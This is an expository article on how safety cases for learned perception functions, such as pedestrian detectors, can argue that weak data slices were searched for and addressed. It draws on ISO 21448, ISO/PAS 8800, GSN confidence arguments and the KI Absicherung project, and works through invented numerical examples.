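# Arguing in a safety case that systematic weaknesses of a learned perception model were found and addressed

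## Safety cases, data slices and systematic weaknesses

A learned perception function is software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and is trained on labelled examples rather than programmed with explicit rules. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car and the obstacle detector in a driverless train. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, so developers cannot check the function line by line against a specification. They run it on large sets of labelled images and count its errors. Many also search those test sets for groups of inputs on which the model does worse than its average, fix what they can, and include the results in a safety case as evidence that they found and addressed the model's systematic weaknesses.

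### The safety case and its readers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. "Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers arguments about other properties, such as security or reliability. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, illustrate the logic with an electrical product. The claim that the product is safe depends on the premise that its makers have controlled the electrical hazard. That premise becomes a claim that depends on the power cable being undamaged, which depends on adequate insulation. Each chain of claims must end in evidence, such as a test result. Adler and Kläs regard the method as suited to technologies with which engineers do not yet have enough experience,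 and learned perception is one of those.

The most important reader of a safety case is an assessor who did not build the system. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the procedure that the German project safe.trAIn worked out for a driverless regional train, which goes into operation only after its safety case passes an independent assessment. Inside the company, the people who decide on release also read the safety case, as do the engineers who later monitor the system in the field and need to know which assumptions to check. An assessor cannot rerun the developer's two years of work, and has no good way to guess what a search covered if the safety case leaves it out.

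Safety engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation whose standard comes from the Assurance Case Working Group; *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, cites Version 3, of 2021. GSN has goals (the claims), strategies (the reasoning steps), solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. A fragment with five nodes might read:

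- Goal 1: the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough throughout its operating conditions.
- Context 1: those conditions are city streets with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, without snow.
- Strategy 1: argue over groups of pedestrians, and not only over the average pedestrian.
- Goal 2: in no group does the miss rate exceed the overall miss rate by more than five percentage points.
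- Solution 1: the report of a search through the test data, for one named version of the model.

Arrows run down from Goal 1 through the strategy to Goal 2 and the report, and the context node is attached to the side of Goal 1. The fragment also needs an assumption node stating that the labels in the test data are correct, and a justification node explaining why five points is the right margin. Both are easy to leave out, and the diagram looks complete without them. GSN records the steps of an argument, but the people who write and read the argument have to judge whether Solution 1 establishes Goal 2 and whether Goal 2 supports Goal 1.

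Context 1 is a small example of an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to operate. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) quote the definition common in the car industry, from the engineering society SAE, which covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as well as features of the road and traffic. They add that any ODD description stays coarse, because nobody can list every property of the world that matters to a camera. For example, "city streets by night" doesn't specify what people wear.

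### Slices, and what an average hides

A slice is a subset of the data that shares one or more describable properties, such as pedestrians at night or children at night. Slices are defined using metadata, which are labels that describe the input rather than the answer the model should give. A systematic weakness, or weak slice, is a slice on which the model's error rate exceeds its overall error rate by a stated margin. A slice search is any procedure, automatic or led by people, that looks for weak slices. Automatic procedures are called slice discovery methods.

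The running example is an invented pedestrian detector. Its developers test it on 200,000 labelled pedestrians, each with nine yes/no attributes, such as "child", "at night" or "partly hidden". Four of the nine are rare, each true of only 5% of pedestrians. A slice fixes some attributes to yes or no and leaves the others open, which gives 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 possible slices. The slices vary widely in size. One rare attribute picks out 10,000 pedestrians. If the rare attributes are independent, two together pick out about 500 pedestrians, and all four about one.

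Now let "child" be one of the rare attributes, and let a fifth of all pedestrians be partly hidden. If the two are independent, partly hidden children make up 1% of the test set, or 2,000 pedestrians. Suppose the detector misses half of them and 3% of everybody else. The overall miss rate is then

0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0347,

or 3.47%. Had the detector treated the hidden children like everyone else, the figure would have been 3.00%. In general a slice that makes up a share *p* of the data, with miss rate *s* against *r* elsewhere, lifts the average by only *p*(*s* − *r*), so a small slice can hardly move it whatever happens inside. Even a detector that missed every single partly hidden child would average 3.97%, and would pass a requirement of "at most 4%".

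Searching one attribute at a time can misidentify the weakness. Partly hidden pedestrians as a whole have a miss rate of 5.35%, which stays under a five-point margin. Children as a whole have a miss rate of 12.4%, which exceeds it, so the search would report "children" as the weakness, although the detector handles the 8,000 children in plain view as well as it handles adults. The developers might then collect thousands of pictures of children in plain view.

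The arithmetic matters more because there is reason to expect weaknesses to be concentrated in important slices rather than spread at random. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a detector may be less accurate on variants of an object that are rare in the data, and that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as frequent, milder ones. The average weights each type of pedestrian by how often it appears, so it gives the least weight to the types where failures are most likely.

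Concentrated errors also undermine one of the vehicle's ordinary defences, which is that it sees the same object more than once. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example written for the British standards body BSI, notes that a detector gets many frames of the same traffic sign, so the decision software has several chances to register it. If each frame were an independent try for the invented detector, the probability of five misses in a row would be about 2 in 100 million at a miss rate of 3%, and 1 in 32 at a rate of 50%. Independence is a generous assumption, since a child behind a parked car tends to stay behind it for the next few frames.

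Under this definition, weakness is relative to the model's own average, so a detector that misses every group equally often has no systematic weakness, however poor it is. A safety case that claims there are no weak slices must therefore also include a requirement on the overall error rate.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

For road vehicles, the standard closest to this problem is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448. It covers hazardous behaviour that occurs without any malfunction, for example because the perception function cannot correctly interpret what is in front of the vehicle. The older ISO 26262 series covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO 21448 aims for the absence of "unreasonable" risk, which ISO (2022) defines as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context according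 to valid societal moral concepts, so test data alone cannot settle whether a risk is unreasonable.

In the standard, a scenario is a sequence of scenes together with the actions and events that link them. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Safe (no hazardous behaviour) | Unsafe (hazardous behaviour) |
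|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers have identified the scenario and the system copes | Developers have identified it and must evaluate and reduce the risk |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of it, and it does no harm | Nobody has thought of it, and it can hurt someone |

Slice search moves scenarios from the unknown and unsafe area to the known and unsafe area. Before the search, the test data contain 2,000 correctly labelled, partly hidden children, but nobody has noticed that the detector misses half of them. Finding this weakness does not in itself make pedestrians safer, but once the developers know about it, their duties change. They can modify the system, restrict its function (for example, by lowering the speed near parked cars) or hand authority back to the driver, all of which ISO lists among the possible measures. They then evaluate the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios.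 If the measure works, the scenario becomes known and safe.

Finding a weak slice is only part of identifying a hazardous scenario. In the standard's model of cause and effect, a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in some element of the system. The element then produces a faulty output, which may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that means "stop". If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means "stop", the output is wrong but the car still does the right thing. ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has traced the whole chain, and this is roughly what a slice search finds. The slice "partly hidden and a child" describes a condition under which the detector fails, but whether the car then fails to brake depends on its other sensors, its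 speed and the frames that follow.

A larger limit is that a search can only find what somebody has recorded and labelled, whereas the unknown area also contains scenarios that nobody has recorded. Abrecht and colleagues hold that some gap between the sampled data and the ODD will always remain. ISO 21448 therefore has a separate clause on unknown scenarios, which requires developers to validate that the residual risk from them is acceptable, and a further clause on monitoring in the field. A developer who reports twelve weak slices has shown that the unknown area used to contain at least twelve problems, but the count does not directly measure how many it contains now.

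### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

In December 2024 ISO extended this framework to AI with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a lighter kind of document than a full International Standard. According to its introduction, applications of AI differ too widely, and the state of the art moves too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document concentrates instead on the principles behind a project-specific assurance argument. One clause covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Another provides for periodic re-evaluation once the system is in use.

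Slice results fit easily into the list of requirements that Hawkins reproduces. Developers must identify the cases in which the AI system meets its safety requirements for only a limited part of the input space, and report them to the people responsible for the surrounding system. They must also produce a document listing the known insufficiencies and the corresponding subdomains of the input space, and a table of weak slices is almost such a document. Finally, they must provide evidence, through verification, of "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", which is much harder to get from a search for weak slices.

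Hawkins's example is a stop sign detector. Safety analysis of the whole vehicle sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles of driving. Combined with frame rate and braking distance, this limit gives a requirement for the detector: correct detection in 95% of frames where a stop sign stands within 80 metres. Hawkins translates this and two companion requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a composite measure of missed, false and misplaced detections. The score must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, not just on average. The levels he sets for these conditions give 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent each viable one. The data set has about 52,000 images, an average of some thirty per combination, but they are unevenly spread. Heavy rain is underrepresented, so synthetic images fill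 the gap. In verification, the chosen model keeps its 0.90 score up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Developers have to report subdomains such as the hazier conditions above that level.

Zeller and Schnitzer observe that ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to develop an assurance argument but does not specify the AI safety requirements that a system must meet. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 also relies on the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle having already been broken down into error rates for the AI component, and that no such breakdown exists for cars that drive themselves with a human on standby. Both objections affect the definition of a weak slice, because a developer who cannot derive its "stated margin" from a vehicle-level target will end up choosing it.

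As of October 2026, anyone writing a safety case still works from the 2022 text of ISO 21448 and the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800, though ISO is revising both. DIN's *Road vehicles* project page dates the start of the ISO 21448 revision, which will produce a second edition, to 14 October 2025. ISO opened the study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards under the same number. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will cover general requirements that hold for any AI technology. Later parts are to cover particular methods, such as machine learning, in detail.

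Those texts leave the argument to the developer. An assessor can believe a developer who says "We searched, found these weaknesses and dealt with them" and still doubt that the car is safe. That statement supports a safety claim only if six premises hold. They concern the data and the search as well as the repairs, and range from the choice of what to search to the acceptability of the remaining risk.

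## What the claim asserts and the premises it needs

### One sentence, four claims

"We searched for systematic weaknesses and addressed them" is an easy sentence to sign, because it fits four claims of very different strength:

- No weak slice exists.
- No weak slice exists above a stated size and a stated error margin.
- The search found no weak slice.
- The developers addressed every weak slice that the search found.

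The claim that no weak slice exists is false for almost any detector that makes mistakes. With enough attributes, one can describe a missed pedestrian so precisely that nobody else fits the description, and that slice has a miss rate of 100%. Excluding one-person slices doesn't fix the claim, because it still covers every property that nobody thought to label. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, Simon Burton holds that a perfect assurance argument will never be possible at design time. He wants monitoring in the field to catch the weaknesses that development missed.

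A safety case needs the version of the claim that specifies a size and a margin, and that version must cover the detector in operation, not just the test set. How useful it is depends on the two numbers. Suppose the developers claim that no slice of 1,000 or more test pedestrians has a miss rate more than five points above the overall rate. Suppose also that a variant of the invented detector misses 40% of pedestrians with two or more of the four rare attributes, and 3% of everyone else. If the attributes are independent, about 2,800 pedestrians have two or more. Only 500 pedestrians have any given pair, too few to count under the claim. Each single rare attribute picks out 10,000 pedestrians with a miss rate of 8.3%, against 3.5% overall, which is just inside the margin. The claim is therefore true even though the detector misses about 1,100 of the 2,800 pedestrians with two or more rare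 attributes. If developers choose the size and margin because their statistics can handle them, they can make a true claim without knowing how it relates to risk.

"The search found no weak slice" describes one run of one procedure on one data set. A search report is enough to support this claim, but the claim would also be true if a bug had made the search miss every weak slice. "The developers addressed every weak slice that the search found" also needs the repair records. This claim is automatically true if the search finds nothing, so a less thorough search makes it easier to support. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice and asks authors to look for ways in which the system may not be safe. A slice search follows that advice, but presenting an empty result as a demonstration of safety does not.

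### The six premises

Six premises connect the findings in the search report to the claim in the safety case. P1 to P4 are the grounds for believing that no other weak slices exist above the stated size and margin. P5 concerns the weak slices on the list, and P6 concerns the remaining risk.

- P1: the search covered the right dimensions. The attributes must include the properties on which the detector's miss rate really depends. Developers can support this by tracing the attributes to the ODD description and the hazard analysis, and by checking them against failures reported from the field. The premise fails if the detector misses people under umbrellas. None of the nine attributes is "carrying an umbrella", so these people scatter across all the slices and raise each miss rate a little.
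- P2: the data suffice in each slice. Counts per slice, with confidence intervals, are the natural evidence, along with a check that the pedestrians come from separate recordings. Three rare attributes together pick out about 25 pedestrians. Even if the detector's true miss rate on such people were 10%, a sample of 25 would more often than not contain two misses or fewer. The measured rate would then be at most 8%, and the slice would pass.
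- P3: the metadata are accurate. A second team can relabel a sample and report the error rate for each slice. Suppose that annotators see only a head and shoulders above a parked car, cannot tell a child from an adult, and enter "adult" for 19 in 20 of the partly hidden children. Only 100 of the 2,000 remain in their proper slice. The other 1,900 join 38,000 partly hidden adults and lift that group's miss rate from 3% to 5.2%, which is within the margin. The weakness has vanished from the table because the annotators had trouble with the same pictures as the detector.
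- P4: the search finds the weak slices present. Even with the right attributes, enough data and correct labels, the procedure can overlook a weak slice. Developers can plant known weaknesses and measure the detection rate, which is the share that the search finds. The variant with the 40% miss rate defeats any search that tries attributes one at a time, because no single attribute exceeds the margin.
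- P5: the developers addressed the weak slices they found. This takes a measure for each slice and a retest on fresh data, covering the other slices too. Retraining might bring the miss rate for partly hidden children down from 50% to 8% and push the rate for wheelchair users at night up from 3% to 15%.
- P6: the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence has to link miss rates to the vehicle's behaviour and to how often each group appears on the road, and compare the result with an acceptance criterion. Partly hidden children are 1% of the test set, but they might be 10% of the pedestrians outside a primary school at eight in the morning. Before any repair, the detector would miss 7.7% of the pedestrians there.

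The premises depend on one another. For example, a detection rate measured on carefully labelled trial data doesn't apply to a search on badly labelled data.

### Risk in one argument, confidence in another

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) splits the safety case in two. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and it cites test reports only as solutions or context. A separate confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023), a set of lecture slides, describes the split as arguing properties of the product versus properties of the argument. The 2011 paper objects that the usual single argument admits anything that might bear on safety, so it grows long and rambling, and missing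 pieces become hard to spot. That is a good reason not to use the obvious GSN structure here, which would put six goals under one top claim.

"The detector has no other weak slice" is a claim about the product. "The labels are accurate" is a claim about a data set, and a car can be dangerous with perfect labels. Under the rule of Hawkins and colleagues, the safety argument looks like this:

- Goal 1: within the ODD, systematic weaknesses of the detector do not make the vehicle's risk unacceptable.
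- Context 1: the ODD, the model version, and the size and margin that define a weak slice.
- Strategy 1: argue over the weak slices on the developers' list, over possible others, and over the risk that remains.
- Goal 2: apart from those on the list, the detector has no weak slice above the stated size and margin. Solution 1 is the search report, and Context 2 is the set of nine attributes.
- Goal 3: for every slice on the list, the detector no longer has the weakness or the vehicle compensates for it. This is P5, and Solution 2 is the record of repairs and retests.
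- Goal 4: the remaining risk is acceptable. This is P6, and Solution 3 is the residual risk assessment.

P1 to P4 belong in the confidence argument, so they don't appear as goals. The confidence argument connects to the safety argument at assurance claim points, which are small black rectangles on the links of the diagram. Each marks an assertion that needs its own justification. On the link from Goal 2 to the search report, the assertion is that the report is good enough evidence, so P2, P3 and P4 attach there. On the link to Context 2, the assertion is that the nine attributes are the appropriate ones, which is P1. On the link from Goal 1 through the strategy to Goals 2, 3 and 4, the assertion is that the three together establish Goal 1. That inference must also be justified, for example by showing that many slices just below the size limit cannot add up to an unacceptable risk. Claim points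 were later added to the notation in Version 3 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes similar points for linking the design-time argument to arguments about safety in operation.

Hawkins and colleagues ask that each piece of evidence be trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and appropriate for the claim it supports. They observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. It covers matters such as whether the labels are accurate and the model version is correct. Appropriateness concerns whether this kind of search, on this much data, can support the claim that there are no other systematic weaknesses. Safety cases will therefore probably document label audits more thoroughly than detection rates.

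A confidence argument has to give a sceptical reader grounds for the assertion, a list of the gaps in knowledge (assurance deficits), and a reason why the remaining gaps don't matter. A gap is tolerable if evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the safety case hardly depends on the point. The first justification would be hard to defend for the 25 pedestrians with three rare attributes, because the data contain too few such people to call a hidden weakness unlikely. The second might work if a radar triggers the brakes independently of the camera. If neither holds, Hawkins and colleagues list four remedies: change the design, restrict the operation, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument. The developers could do the last by staging and filming several hundred more such pedestrians. The search for gaps has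 no natural end, and in Hawkins and colleagues' worked example, an insulin pump, one gap is that the word processor might have corrupted the design document. They accept that a large safety case may not have room for a confidence argument at every link, and would then start with the assertions that contribute most to reducing risk.

### Claim points for a learned model

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, applied this scheme to a learned pedestrian detector. They placed six claim points, covering the assumptions about the ODD, the performance target, the training process, the training data, the test data and the performance evidence. The core of their paper is a formula for what a test result contributes. In simplified notation:

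E(s) > T ⇒ P(G) > C

Here *s* is the test sample, E(s) is the measured score, and T is the target that the developers set for that score. G is the statement "the detector meets its safety guarantee on an input from the operating conditions", and C is the probability that the safety case requires. For example, a developer might claim that finding 97% of the test pedestrians implies finding at least 96% of those on the road. This implication isn't a logical law, so the developer has to argue that the sample can expose faults and represents the domain, and that the measurement tracks real performance and extends to inputs nobody sampled.

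Burton and colleagues conclude that ordinary test sets give an overall evaluation but do not necessarily reveal systematic problems, such as a detector that relies too much on people's legs. They looked for this problem in a small network trained on CityPersons, a public set of street images. They picked out ten feature maps (the outputs of individual learned filters) that responded mainly to the lower body. On 383 images from Munich, these maps were active for 80 to 85% of the pedestrians, and for 5 to 25% after the researchers masked the lower half of each person. This shows that parts of the network specialise in legs. It is weaker evidence that the detector relies on legs too much, because they chose the maps for responding to the lower body, so a drop after masking is roughly what one would expect. They don't report how many more pedestrians the detector missed. The miss rate on a "legs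 hidden" slice of the test data would show this directly.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use the term "assurance uncertainty", which includes not knowing how far the estimated failure rate is from the actual rate in operation. Their estimate treats every sampled input as equally likely, but inputs on the road follow a distribution that nobody knows exactly, as in the primary school example.

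Most of the six premises have a counterpart in their argument structure. The structure includes claims that the developers have defined the input domain well enough (P1), that the datasets are a suitable selection from it (P2) and that the metadata are accurate enough (P3), and claims about measures that reduce or mitigate insufficiencies (P5). The top-level claim also includes an acceptable failure rate, which is close to P6. P4 has no claim of its own. The closest claim is that the developers know the model's performance limitations well enough for the rest of the system to compensate. A successful search would produce that knowledge, but an assessor still has to ask how the developers know their search succeeded.

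Burton and Herd also grade uncertainty on a four-level scale adapted from the economist Sheila Dow. The lower two levels concern random variation and statistical confidence, which developers can measure. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether anyone understands the underlying structure. A shortage of data in a slice (P2) shows up as a wide confidence interval, but a missing attribute (P1) belongs at the fourth level and does not show up in any confidence interval. For pedestrian recognition, they rate the incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian as potentially severe uncertainty or even ignorance. Their suggested remedies include requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, and assuming a more restricted environment. Both change the task rather than the search, which seems right because more slicing along the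 same nine attributes would not help.

### Direct evidence, or backing for an average

In the GSN argument above, the slice results are direct evidence about failures and support Goal 2. A single overlooked weak slice above the size and margin thresholds makes that goal false, so the search needs a high detection rate and the thresholds must be based on the risk. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg argue in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* that overall accuracy is not a sufficient criterion for safety and that developers must also assess the causes of deviations, which points towards this use of slice results.

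Many developers will want to use the same table differently. Their safety argument rests on the average, say a measured 3.47% against a limit of 4%, and the slice analysis sits in the confidence argument as a reason to trust that average. What the search has to prove then changes, because the question is now whether the average will hold on the road, where the mix of pedestrians differs. If slice *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the test set and *q*ₖ of the pedestrians on the road, and has miss rate *r*ₖ in both, the two averages differ by

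Σ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ) *r*ₖ

where the slices must not overlap and must together cover everybody. Partly hidden children have a miss rate of 50%, and the average passes the 4% limit once they exceed about 2.1% of pedestrians.

An overlooked weak slice does not undermine a claim about the average as long as its share on the road matches its share in the test set, because the average already includes its misses. The search can therefore find fewer of the weak slices, but the developers need to know the shares on the road, which they could mostly ignore when looking for weak slices. They also need a different margin. If no slice is more than five percentage points above 3.47%, then no mixture of those slices can exceed 8.47%, but this doesn't show that the average will stay below a limit of 4%. To guarantee that for any mixture, every slice would have to stay below 4%.

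Supporting the average is easier but shows less, since even a trustworthy average can hide poor performance on a small group. A safety case may use the table for both purposes if it states which claim each result supports. It should also state that the average and the slice results come from the same images and labels. Hawkins and colleagues warn about separate lines of argument that share an underlying gap, and a labelling error here could weaken both.

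### Keeping induction at the leaves

An argument is deductive if true premises guarantee the conclusion, and inductive if they only make it probable, as when someone generalises from a test sample. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist John Rushby's proposal that every internal step of a safety case should be deductive, and that induction should occur only at the leaves, where evidence supports a claim directly.

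An argument breaks this rule if one of its intermediate steps is "We searched and found twelve weak slices, so there are no others." Salay and colleagues' template offers an alternative. It starts from a bound on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among hazardous driving situations. Within each situation, it divides the misperception rate among conditions such as rain or crowding, which serve as slices. A final condition, called "nominal", covers everything the named conditions leave out. The conditions cover all cases by construction, so adding up the bounds follows from probability theory. The inductive step comes when the developers estimate a rate for each condition from test data.

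They tried this on a detector that finds cars in laser scans, for the situation of a stopped car ahead. From the braking distances and the behaviour of the tracking software, they worked out that the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55, before a crash can follow. They separated crowded scenes from the rest:

| | Crowded scenes | All other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 67 | 1,479 |
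| Measured miss rate per frame | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Upper bound at 99% confidence | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |

An ordinary slice search would not flag the crowded scenes, because their measured miss rate is the lower of the two. But they account for almost 90% of the combined risk bound while making up only about 4% of scenes. This is because the true miss rate could be much higher than the rate measured on 67 frames, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with the miss rate. The failure of P2 therefore shows up in the bound, whereas a slice search would report only "no weakness found".

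The leftover condition is the weak point of the argument. Its average miss rate includes misses from weak slices that nobody found, but an average is the wrong input for a mixed group, because the crash formula depends on repeated misses of the same object. If nobody had noticed the invented pedestrian detector's weakness on partly hidden children, the formula would use the pooled miss rate of 3.47% and put the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames at about 4 in a billion. But the detector misses partly hidden children 50% of the time, so they almost always reach 14 misses. They are 1% of all pedestrians, so the true overall chance is about 1 in 100. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the nominal condition should be split further, in case it contains cases that aren't nominal, and that their assumption of independent frames fails for unusual cars.

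Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that evaluation without a stable ground truth weakens the deductive foundation of safety cases and shifts the reasoning towards induction and statistics. They have mainly generative and agentic systems in mind. A pedestrian detector has labelled answers, so the objection has less force here, and the sums in Salay and colleagues' template remain valid. But the template gives no way to deduce P1 or P4. Both fall under the leaf for "everybody else", where the developers have to look for groups with a high miss rate as well as measure the average.

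## The argument structure of the KI Absicherung project

The partners in the German research project KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") listed the known failings of deep neural networks (DNNs), the kind of learned model behind most camera-based detectors. They built the safety argument around what developers do about each failing. Salay and colleagues, by contrast, start from the probability of a crash and divide it among driving situations.

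### From safety goals to evidence

The project ran from July 2019 to June 2022. In *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, Hüger (2021) counts 24 partners led by Volkswagen, including carmakers, suppliers, universities and research institutes. The budget was €41 million, of which the federal economics ministry paid €19.2 million. In *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, Blank (2022) explains that the partners wanted an industry consensus on method and used pedestrian detection to demonstrate it. They built five kinds of detector, from ones that draw boxes around pedestrians to ones that estimate three-dimensional body poses.

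*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) sets out the overall scheme, which Hüger's slides reproduce. A hazard analysis of the whole vehicle yields safety goals, such as not hitting a pedestrian who crosses the road, and these yield requirements on the detector. The team then lists "DNN-specific safety concerns", underlying issues of such networks that may harm safety. For each concern, developers choose measures, which can change the data, the network, the tests or the surrounding system. They also choose metrics to check whether the measures work. The results on these metrics become the evidence at the bottom of a GSN argument.

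Hüger applies this approach to brittleness, the tendency of a network to fail when an image changes slightly. The requirement is that performance holds up under reasonable perturbations, which the team derives from the ODD, the data and the sensor's specifications. The metric is performance on corrupted images. One measure is AugMix, a training method that blends distorted copies of each image. The team tests it on 14 kinds of corruption absent from training, and its effect on the metric serves as evidence.

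An improvement in the metric shows that the training helped, not that the result is good enough. If retraining cut the invented detector's miss rate for partly hidden children from 50% to 30%, it would be an effective measure, but the detector would still miss almost a third of them. For many of these metrics, nobody has enough experience to say what level is sufficient. The later railway project safe.trAIn tied each concern to a requirement that evidence either meets or fails.

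*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) lists several of the project's concerns that either cause weak slices or hide them from a search: wrong or missing labels and metadata, unrepresentative data, an inadequate ODD specification, and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. The project's list does not use the term "weak slices". As with the nine attributes of the invented detector, it is hard to show that the list is complete.

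### Arguing that the risk is sufficiently absent

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, worked out a template for the part of the safety case that is specific to neural networks. Their example is a pedestrian detector that feeds an emergency brake, and the conclusion they want is a "sufficient absence of risk" from the network's insufficiencies. They leave out hardware faults, software bugs and redundancy between sensors. The template has one goal for each of three ways in which a network can fail to generalise:

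- Performance: the network performs safely across the relevant describable aspects of its input domain.
- Logic: the network represents the relevant concepts and reasons correctly with them. A network trained on biased data might instead report a pedestrian below every traffic light.
- Stability: slight disturbances, such as dirt on the lens, faulty pixels or a deliberate attack, do not change the output.

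Slice analysis belongs under the performance goal. Schwalbe and colleagues ask for sufficient overall performance and, separately, for sufficient performance on each safety-critical subset. Developers must argue over all relevant attributes, such as age, occlusion and weather, and over combinations of them. This improved on the slightly earlier template in Schwalbe and Schels (2020), *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*. The corresponding goal in that template is that the network performs safely on a representative test set, which a good average could satisfy.

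The new wording is demanding. Nobody can argue separately over all 19,682 slices of the invented test set, so much depends on which slices count as "relevant", and the template has no rule for deciding that. It recommends ontologies, structured vocabularies of things that occur in traffic, as a starting point for finding attributes. Developers could find "umbrella" in an ontology, but they still wouldn't know whether umbrellas matter for this network, let alone whether umbrellas at night do.

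How far a slice result generalizes also depends on whether the network meets the logic and stability goals. A miss rate measured on 2,000 partly hidden children applies to other such children only if the network treats similar children alike. Schwalbe and colleagues give the example that a network that detects a pedestrian should still do so when a distant traffic light changes. If it does not, the measured rate depends partly on the backgrounds that happened to be in the test set, and slicing by age and occlusion would not reveal this. However, the evidence for the logic goal is limited. Schwalbe (2022) reviews the available methods in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that reprints the paper, and finds a particular need for quantitative ways to check what a network has learned against human knowledge of the domain.

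Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that verification and validation alone cannot give sufficient confidence in safety. Test data may not represent conditions on the road, and nobody can tell how much an image can change before its test result no longer holds. Good development practice cannot provide the missing confidence either, because there is too little field experience with neural networks in automated driving. They therefore recommend using every type of evidence together.

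### Four categories of evidence

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sorts the evidence in a safety case into four categories, using a causal model of how failures arise. KI Absicherung used four categories of this kind. In the project's model, causes such as limitations in the training data leave the network with insufficiencies, which can lead to failures. Developers can reduce the insufficiencies during design or limit their effects during operation.

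- Residual failure rates: direct estimates of how often the network fails, such as the miss rate on a test set. The project's researchers consider such estimates unlikely to be statistically meaningful on their own, because networks respond unevenly to small changes in the input and developers can test only so many samples.
- Evaluation of insufficiencies: tests for specific defects, such as brittleness, poor generalisation or unreliable confidence scores. Such a defect can cause failures, and it can also undermine trust in the measured failure rate.
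- Design-time controls: evidence that what the developers did to improve the network worked. They often cannot measure a direct effect on performance, so the argument may be qualitative or may rest on how rigorously they applied the method.
- Operation-time controls: evidence that safeguards work while the vehicle is driving. One example is a monitor that recognises images unlike the training data, so that the system can discard them.

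A table of slice results could go into any of the four categories. The miss rate for partly hidden children is a residual failure rate for one class of pedestrian and also a sign of poor generalisation. Searching for weaknesses and retraining the model is a design-time control. If the car is designed to slow down near parked cars because of these results, the table supports an operation-time control.

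The choice of category affects what the developers have to prove. KI Absicherung presents its tool for finding systematic weaknesses as a design-time control, for which evidence of rigour can count. A team could then report that three analysts spent four weeks with the tool and followed the procedure. This would be good evidence that the developers improved the network, but poor evidence that no other weak slices exist. To show that none exist, the developers have to meet the standard of the second category, which concerns whether a defect is present, and they need to know how often their procedure misses one.

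### A criterion that needs slices

The project's researchers offer a sample acceptance criterion for pedestrian detection that requires a "remaining accuracy rate" of at least 95% and residual errors "distributed equally across all scenarios". The remaining accuracy rate is the share of inputs that the network gets right with a confidence score above some threshold, such as 70%.

A single number for the whole test set is enough to test the first part. The invented detector misses 3.47% of pedestrians. If it finds another 1.5% of them with too little confidence, its remaining accuracy rate is 95.03%, which passes. The second part concerns differences between groups, so only slice analysis can test it. The detector fails this part because partly hidden children are 1% of the pedestrians but 14% of the misses (1,000 of 6,940).

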